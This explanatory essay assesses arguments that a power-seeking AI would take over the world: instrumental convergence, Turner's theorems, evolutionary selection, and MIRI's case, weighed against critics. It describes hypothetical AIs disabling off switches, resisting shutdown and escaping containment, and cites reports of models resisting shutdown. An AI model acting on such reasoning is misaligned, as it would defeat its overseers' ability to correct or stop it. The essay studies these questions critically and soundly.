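# Would an AI that wants to rule the world succeed? The argument from power, the analogy with evolution, and their critics

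## What the claim says, and what "capable enough" means

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain control over the world's major decisions and resources, and humans could not reverse it. People who study the possibility disagree both about whether an AI would attempt this and about whether an attempt would work. Some argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather power, and that a capable enough AI would get it. Others argue from evolution that if AIs vary and multiply, the ones that seek power and copy themselves will crowd out the rest. Critics reply that intelligence is not the same as power, or that because people breed machines, machines do not evolve as wild animals do.

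In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. A small group of pessimists expects human extinction by default. Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, and other writers doubt that the risk is even that serious.

Humans could lose their say over the future and go on living, so a takeover need not mean extinction. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several things that might happen to people. Under "domination", AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under "incapacitation", people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties. Under "disenfranchisement", which comes closest to takeover, humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape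 civilisation. Extinction would bring disenfranchisement with it. A takeover would also remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the large decisions. Whether the AI would then kill anyone depends on what it did with its control.

### Origins

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler thought that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy. He also noticed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, and that machines depend on people to reproduce. So he expected humans to end up like horses and dogs, well treated because the machines would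 need them. (He then called for the destruction of every machine, in a tone that is hard to take wholly at face value.)

A century later, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Gizmodo). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He did not think an off switch would be enough. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reproduces a 1970 passage in which Good imagined the machine recommending its own operators, seeing that they were well paid, and later replacing them with robots.

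Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the case most bluntly in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He argued that humans must owe their dominance to intelligence, since other animals are stronger and faster, and that machines will rule because they will become more intelligent than humans. But in the same article he thought that if someone were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, people could probably just drop that person into the Thames at night. This fits poorly with his main argument, because if intelligence alone explained dominance, that person ought to win. In Warwick's account, machines are different because they spread across networks, control weapons and are too useful to switch off, which are facts about their position in the world as much as about their intellect.

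### Models, weights, copies and agents

A current AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text, into an output. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how engineers make a language model. They arrange billions of numbers in repetitive structures, then refine them over months by running an optimisation procedure over trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads ordinary code, so a company can train a model without knowing everything it will do.

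Since the weights are only numbers, a computer can copy them exactly, and shutting down one running copy doesn't affect the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train one very capable future model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He adds that the copies could work on unrelated tasks or all together. Unlike a human plotter, a model with access to enough hardware isn't limited to one body and doesn't have to recruit other people.

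A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and lets it carry out a task over many steps. An agent is goal-directed, in the sense that matters for takeover, only if it chooses actions because they tend to bring about some outcome and changes its actions when they stop doing so. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge stock of fixed if-then responses. It would do the job well enough, but it would never find a strange new way to tidy the house.

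"Wanting" here doesn't imply feeling either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Kraus reviews, say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins.

### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument from power runs as follows.

1. An AI has some goal.
2. Power helps with that goal.
3. So the AI seeks power.
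4. The AI is capable enough to get it.
5. So the AI gains control, and humans cannot take it back.

Bales follows Carlsmith in using "power" broadly, to mean anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money. Under this definition, the claim that power is useful is nearly true by definition. People can still dispute whether a given AI's actual goal is one that power serves, and how much power that goal requires. The general thesis that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

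The step from "power helps" to "the AI seeks power" also needs support. The effort and risk of gaining power may outweigh its benefit to the task. And Amodei points out that developers can train a model in how to carry out its tasks as well as in what goals to pursue, so it need not work out its methods from its goals alone.

There is another gap between getting power and controlling the world, since many firms and governments have a great deal of power but do not rule the world. Grace distinguishes two ways AIs might cross this gap. They might do it quickly, through new technology, clever scheming or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by gathering more money and influence than humans do until humans have little left.

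An AI that wants to rule the world already satisfies the first three steps, whether it reached that goal by its own reasoning or, as Bales and colleagues note, a person gave it the goal on purpose. Whether it would succeed depends on the last two steps.

### Certain, probable, possible

The same slogan is used for three different conclusions, that such an AI would certainly succeed, that it probably would, and that it could. Warwick has asserted something close to each. In the 1997 article, he says human rule "will come to an end". In an interview recorded by Christopher in *Kevin Warwick*, he says something more intelligent and more powerful than humans would "most likely" be in control. He told The Independent only that a new form of life on the planet was possible and that it would be crazy to rule it out.

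These conclusions need very different evidence. Describing one route that nobody can rule out is enough to show that an AI could take over, but showing that it certainly would means showing that every defence fails, including defences nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares make this stronger claim, comparing humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus's objections, such as tighter security at AI companies and cheap models that monitor other models, target the stronger claim and weaken it. They do much less to weaken the claim that a takeover could happen, and Kraus acknowledges this, writing that uncertainty "cuts both ways".

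The chance that an attempt would succeed is also different from the chance that a takeover will happen, which is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if it does, the chance of a takeover is 5 per cent. Amodei, for example, thinks that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. But he rejects the view that AIs must end up seeking power, which he thinks mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof.

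### What "capable enough" means

If "sufficiently capable" means "able to win", then "a sufficiently capable AI would succeed" is true by definition. It is like saying that a sufficiently strong swimmer would cross the Pacific. No evidence could count against that claim, and it gives no reason to think that any swimmer will ever do it.

Hardly anyone makes the mistake so openly, but definitions can introduce it. In the interview with Christopher, Warwick's future ruler is "more intelligent and more powerful" than humans, which puts much of the conclusion into the premise. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. An AI that is better than all of humanity at war would presumably win a war against humanity. The definition is legitimate, but the dispute then becomes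 whether an AI that thinks better than people would also have the military capacity.

The claim has content when capability is defined separately from victory. Good's definition does this because it mentions only intellectual activities, and Amodei's more detailed definition does too. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, and completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. An AI could meet this definition and still lose. Its operators might cut the power in time, other AIs might side with humans, or the weapon it needed might depend on experiments that take years however clever the experimenter is.

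The useful question is therefore how likely an AI with a given level of ability is to succeed. The level most often discussed is superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including planning, science and persuasion. Someone could deny even the weak claim that *some* level of purely cognitive ability would guarantee success, by arguing that no amount of thinking gets a mind out of a sealed box.

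The claim also needs to specify whom the AI surpasses and what resources it has. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and also of one "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much stronger condition. Grace objects that arguments for takeover often slide from beating any single person to beating a whole society, and that the people in question will have AI tools of their own. Resources matter because one copy on a rented computer and a million copies in a data centre can have different chances of success even with the same weights.

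Assuming a lower level of capability changes the argument considerably. In a discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one commenter objected to a proposed rewrite describing AIs about as good as human professionals, because it "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". Such AIs would have to rely largely on their numbers. Bales and colleagues call this "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and if they cooperated they might seize power that none of them could seize alone.

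Critics can also make an empty argument by defining "intelligence" as only what goes on inside a mind. Intelligence is then trivially distinct from power, but this doesn't show that it cannot obtain power.

### One winner, or whichever machines seek power

The single-agent version of the argument, discussed so far, concerns one AI that beats everyone else. With software, it can be unclear what counts as one AI. Good (1962) remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. A million copies that share a goal and act together therefore count as a single agent.

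In the population version, most AIs may be harmless, but if some seek power and the others do not, the ones that seek it end up holding it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, rightly treat this as a separate argument from instrumental convergence, because it rests on natural selection. The argument's best-known advocate is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

Biologists have a standard test for when natural selection operates. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject:

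- Variation: the members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed that they require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance, such as genes, nor scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still subject to natural selection if one divides faster than the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same conditions to AIs, which differ from one another, pass on features to later systems and spread at different rates.

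Small differences in copying compound quickly. Suppose that one AI in a thousand seeks power, and that such an AI leaves twice as many copies as a harmless one in each round. After ten rounds, the power-seekers are about half the population. After twenty, only about one AI in a thousand is harmless. Lewontin gives a real case from the evening primrose, in which pollen of one genetic type outdoes another by 2.7 to 1, enough to make the losing gene ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

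No AI in this example plans anything, and none needs to be a superintelligence. But the calculation only gives the number of copies. Bacteria vastly outnumber people and do not govern them, so the population version needs a further premise linking spread to control. It also requires that copies and successors inherit power-seeking, and that this trait helps systems spread even while people are choosing which ones to keep. If people reliably delete the power-seeking systems, those systems will become rarer.

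The single-agent version instead requires an AI with a goal that power would help it achieve and enough ability to defeat humans and rival AIs together. It normally also requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead over all rivals large enough to let the AI take control of the world.

Some writers think that humans could lose control with even less. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argue that people could lose their influence because machines become the more competitive choice for almost every job in society, including making decisions. This could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AIs.

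Because the two versions rest on different premises, an answer to one may not answer the other. If a company made its own AI perfectly safe, it would remove one possible winner but do little to stop other developers' systems from varying and spreading. Strict human control over which AIs get copied would stop the spread of power-seekers that people can recognise, but it would not stop one very capable system that behaved well until it had a chance to win.

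## Why power would help with almost any goal

The second step of the argument from power is that power helps with whatever goal an AI has. People who argue for this usually begin with staying switched on, a much more modest aim than ruling the world. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) writes that a chess robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. His nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, but some people at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, to object to it.

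Omohundro gave a fuller statement earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expects advanced AIs of any design to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a "drive" he means a tendency that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so his claim allows that designers might prevent these behaviors.

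Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supplied the best-known example. His slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) reads "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". According to an article in Scientific American, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

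Russell gives a simple version of the argument in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. This plan requires neither hatred nor a survival instinct, so the objection that only evolution produces a will to live does not answer the argument.

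Russell calls this a simple mathematical observation, and he is right about his toy world. But the result depends on the coffee being the *only* thing that counts. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. If the robot also gives the human even slight weight, so that it counts pressing the button as a loss of more than 0.01, it will leave the button alone. The example shows how a harmless goal can produce harmful behaviour in a machine that cares about nothing else, but not how common such machines will be.

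The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. He holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers the other five. Bostrom pairs this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are right, someone could predict part of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its final goal.

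### Turner's theorem

Examples like these don't show how general the pattern is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle that with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

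In a simple example, an agent must choose between two actions. The first leads to a single final state, which could be permanent shutdown. The second lets the agent choose any one of three other final states. Only the final state matters to the agent. If the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action gives access to three of the four, so it is best 3 times in 4. If it gave access to 99 states instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

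The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 different orders, and in 18 of them the 10 is reached through the second action. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They compare the rearrangements to voters. If one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another (and some further conditions hold), the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

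They also define power as a quantity. In words, it is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions. The subtraction leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the small case has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

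These models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its long-run average reward will, for most reward functions, avoid such a state if it could settle in at least two others. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends permanently when a ghost catches the player, but a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

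The paper makes strong assumptions. The agent sees the whole state of a finite world and follows an exactly optimal policy, although the paper acknowledges that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Its proofs about shutdown also don't establish that an agent would take over. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, and it says that when power-seeking disempowers others is not yet formally understood.

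Later work relaxed the assumption that the system makes optimal decisions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the system's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power *insofar as* they optimise their training reward.

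### What the count leaves out

The share of rearranged rewards that favour power-seeking is not the probability that an AI will seek power, because nobody builds an AI by shuffling rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

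Thorstad's other objection does more damage to the counting method. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small case, with nine sheep-counting states against the original three, the harmless option would be best 9 times in 12. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or it fails because a clever agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. A defender could count only the differences that the agent cares about, but that requires knowing what it cares about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

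### Having power and going after it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that power would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow with all sorts of ends, but Gallow is not going to spend a lifetime trying to get it. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

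A modest penalty changes the result in the small case. If the rewards are still evenly spread between 0 and 1, but the agent loses 0.25 for taking the second action, each action is best about half the time. With a penalty of 0.4, the second action is best only 36 per cent of the time, even though the room behind it offers as much power as before.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, and asks what she would probably do. In a one-off choice between any two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In more complex decisions, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)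 Gallow finds no general lean towards survival, resources or technology.

Keeping options open can even conflict with staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it. This looks perverse, and an agent with a project outside the game would presumably take the safe option, but it would do so because of that project. Anyone who assumes random desires in order to predict that an AI will protect itself has to accept this prediction too.

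In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends what he calls a grain of truth in the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing resources might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

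But real choices seldom offer more of everything. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. One position lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it avoids the disaster for certain rather than 5 times in 6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets that outcome half the time rather than a third of the time. Neither position is simply more powerful, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown in this way.

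### An agent that lets chances pass

In all these models, the agent takes any opportunity worth taking. Grace questions whether useful AIs need to be like that. A utility maximiser always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, and for many such measures it has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be cubes could settle on red cubes, but they would compete for energy if it were scarce.

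No physical system can do enough computation to maximise perfectly, so Grace calls real systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A system that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees, is far towards the other end. An AI that works to make Walmart profitable could fall well short of that. It would forecast demand and make strategic plans, but it would never build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

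Grace suspects that buyers would often prefer weakly goal-directed AIs, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This is plausible for an AI that manages stock, but less reassuring for one bought to find strategies nobody has thought of. Grace grants that more strongly goal-directed systems have an advantage here, because they can automate high-level strategy. She also thinks that humans are enough like maximisers to be alarming, even though they may not be very far along the spectrum of goal-directedness. Weak goal-directedness is therefore a good reason to expect that many AIs will pass up chances to gain power, but not that all of them will.

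### From some power to all of it

Even an AI that pursues power may want only a little. Thorstad points out that most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People hold back partly from fear of failure, but also because they care about other things that the robbery would damage, and most of them find world domination unappealing. An AI that finds power useful would try to take over only if it wanted so much power that humans would lose theirs, and thought the gain was worth that loss.

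Whether an AI should try to take control depends on how much better off it would be than if it carried on as it is. As a rough calculation, let total control be worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and carrying on some value *s* in between. If nothing else matters to it, it should try only when its chance of success is greater than *s*. An AI that wants to translate documents, and already does so nearly as well as it could, might have an *s* of 0.95, so it would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of winning. The standard example in this literature, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, has a tiny *s* because one factory makes almost nothing compared with what a whole planet could yield, so it should try even if its chance of success is very low.

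But if the translator became able enough to be 99 per cent sure of winning, the same calculation would favour trying, since nobody could interrupt its translations in a world it controlled. Whether an AI seeks control can therefore depend on whether it would succeed. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind he models if they had a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Where even the strongest agents face many rivals and can't hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

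One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without disempowering the others. Conflict begins when they want different things and stop deferring, so the threat an AI's power poses to people depends partly on how far its goals differ from theirs.

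### Evidence from trained systems

An AI could also come to want power without first reasoning that power would be useful. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. In places with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from such failures, because they often involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But the agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means of opening chests. If training can do this with keys, it could conceivably do it with money or influence, and the arguments about costs would then be somewhat weaker. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

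Thorstad also tested one of Russell's examples, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself in that position. It listed sensible strategies, and refused when he suggested giving people tumours. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do with a real laboratory, since a model gives nothing up by refusing in a conversation.

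By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* describes resistance to shutdown as one of several basic drives that AIs are beginning to exhibit. It argues that theory both explains the behaviour of o1, another OpenAI model, and gives reason to expect similar incidents.

A sceptic can accept that a model resisted shutdown and still deny that it had a motive. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model given a scene in which engineers are about to shut down an AI may just be continuing the story. Likewise, GPT-4o may have been playing the part of a conscientious superintelligence in Thorstad's conversation.

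A high rate of resistance to shutdown wouldn't show that a model resists in order to finish its task, because it could also be continuing a familiar story. Experimenters can learn more by changing the set-up. If the model resists for the sake of its task, it should stop once it has finished the task or another copy can finish it, and it should look for a second method if someone blocks its first. If it is continuing a story, it should respond to the drama, and so resist less when the shutdown notice is a dull line in a configuration file, even if the threat to the task is the same. Experimenters would also have to rule out that the model misunderstood its orders and took "finish the task" to outrank "allow the shutdown".

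If a model disables its off switch, it may not matter much to the person holding the switch whether the model was only acting out a story. The difference matters more for takeover, because gaining control of the world would presumably take many steps in unfamiliar conditions. A system that was only continuing a familiar plot would have no particular reason to find a new approach when its first one failed.

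## The case that a superintelligence would win

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues in a chapter titled "We'd Lose" that humanity would lose to a superintelligence that tried to take over and looked for a new approach when its first one failed. The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, answers common objections. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly. It separates the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be motivated to disempower humanity from the claim that it would be able to. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure depends on both claims, so they must be at least as confident that such a superintelligence would be able to disempower humanity.

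### Predicting the winner

Almost anyone who plays chess against Stockfish will lose, and can know this beforehand without knowing any of the moves. A person who could predict every move would play as well as Stockfish. Adler's review, titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book divides predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls" in this way. Predicting that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water is an easy call, but predicting the path of each molecule is a hard one. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the route to a takeover as a hard call and its result as an easy one, so they don't think they need to say how a superintelligence would win.

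Russell, whom *The Problem* quotes, asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard, on which machines take in more information and look further ahead than humans do. This comparison works only if greater skill gives an advantage in the real world. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent because there are so few moves. AISafety.info, an introductory website, states this condition and says the real world easily meets it. A superintelligence could make money, persuade people, break into computers, invent weapons, or combine all of these. *The Problem* argues that the world is harder to defend than a chessboard, because people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them.

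Extra options favour the side that is better at finding them. But unlike chess, the world also contains luck and hidden information, which give the weaker side more chances. People also know that Stockfish will win from its record over many games. A superintelligence has no such record against humanity, so the prediction that it would win has to rest on how large the gap in ability is and how much that gap matters.

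*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* tries to quantify this with a rating scale like the one in the video game Dota 2. In an otherwise even match, a player rated 1,500 points higher gives their team odds of about 3 to 1. The best players are rated about 12,000 points above an average one, which is eight times that gap, so the odds become 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The essay concludes that an AI would take control if its decisions were only slightly, but consistently, better than people's. But the odds of 6,561 to 1 come from an enormous gap in skill, and a 1,500-point gap gives odds of only 3 to 1.

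A small edge can be decisive over many rounds. Suppose two players have 100 chips each and bet one chip at a time until one of them has everything. A player who wins 51 per cent of the bets will end up with all the chips about 98 per cent of the time. If that player starts with one chip against 100, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the player with one chip instead wins 75 per cent of the bets, the chance of taking everything is about two in three.

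The chess argument supports the conclusion that an AI would win if it had a very large advantage in most exchanges, or a smaller advantage and plenty of resources. Nobody knows how large an advantage or how many resources a real superintelligence would have, so it is fairer to conclude that it would probably win.

### Chimpanzees, tigers and five-year-olds

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a parable from the book under review in which gods compete to make their own species dominant. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god can't see how an animal could think its way into orbit when its metabolism doesn't produce rocket fuel. Humans did reach orbit, by making the fuel outside their bodies. In a question session with the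 podcast Bankless, recorded in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky likewise says that humans became powerful by inventing new technology, not by making clever use of the grass and trees on the savanna.

Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, but people have power over them. AISafety.info argues that humans would win even if all the world's chimpanzees banded together and were as numerous as humans. This comparison is better evidence than chess because it concerns real control over rivals.

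However, the rise of humans is only one case, and it was slow. In the parable, two million years pass between the hominid-god's boast and the moon landing, and the bacteria-god can fairly reply that brains have not been much of an advantage so far. Chimpanzees also didn't build humans, choose which ones to keep, or control their power supply. The analogy shows that a gap in intelligence can lead to total control, and makes it plausible that a large gap usually would, given long enough, but it doesn't show that the weaker side would have no time to react.

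Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, points out in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that a single tiger can eat a single human, although humanity could easily wipe out tigers. If AI takes humanity's place in this analogy, anyone using it has to explain whether there will be one superintelligence or many, and why many would cooperate.

Piper prefers the analogy of a parent and a five-year-old. Young children are astounded, she writes, that an adult can work out what happened without seeing it, even when the superglue is missing from the garage, pooled on the floor and all over their hands. Children don't know what will give them away, so their plans to trick or trap an adult usually fail. Piper thinks human plans to imprison a superintelligence would fail for the same reason. Even if security experts designed a perfect plan, she doubts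 that people would follow it, since the United States can't stop its most valuable chips from reaching China.

This is a good argument that containment would fail, but a weaker one that the AI would go on to rule the world. Parents also have the money and the house keys, and they are physically stronger, whereas an AI starts out on a computer that belongs to someone else.

### Two hundred years in a week

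*The Problem* suggests picturing a superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. MIRI bases this partly on hardware, since transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That ratio doesn't directly give a speed of thought, because a transistor switching once may do much less than a neuron firing once. At 10,000 times human speed, a week contains about 190 years of thinking, which MIRI rounds to two hundred years of scientific progress. MIRI expects the AI to win for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

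AI has passed quickly through the range of human ability before. In the board game Go, it went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to keep up by enhancing their brains. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the idea to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that could compete with the Model T.

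But two centuries of thinking would produce less than two centuries of progress, because scientists also have to run experiments. The supplement illustrates this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long.

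The same arithmetic greatly reduces MIRI's figure. If a research project spends 1 per cent of its time waiting for results, thinking 10,000 times faster speeds up the project only about 99 times, so a week yields about two years of progress. If waiting takes up 10 per cent, a week yields about ten weeks of progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a faster thinker could spend less time on experiments by finding the answer in existing data, replacing a slow test with a quick one, running many tests in parallel, or building a device that works whichever of its guesses turns out to be right. When Einstein completed the theory of general relativity in 1915, it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, four years before its famous test during a solar eclipse. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and finished two years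 early.

The reply is right that thinking can replace some experiments, but these examples don't show how many. Finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is far less than a hundredfold gain, and general relativity is a favourable case because the old data happened to be informative. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each employee at an AI company. The main finding was that progress would probably still have to wait for experiments, because these need a lot of computing power, although the AIs could probably get significantly more out of each one. Experiments on living cells would presumably be harder to speed up than these, which run entirely on computers.

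If the AI could get past this bottleneck, the technology might be very powerful. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the supplement's longest discussion of the subject, uses algae as proof that microscopic, solar-powered factories can exist and can double their numbers in less than a day. A gram of something that doubled every day would weigh a billion tonnes after fifty days. Natural selection built algae through a long series of small changes, nearly all of which had to be useful on their own, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever designer to do much better.

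Real algae have not buried the planet, because they run out of light and nutrients and other organisms eat them. A designed organism would face limits too, though perhaps less strict ones. Algae show that such machines are physically possible, which supports the claim that an AI could win. The claim that it would win also requires the AI to design a working version, with few tests, before anyone stops it, and this step depends on superintelligence more than any other in the argument.

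### Acting without a body

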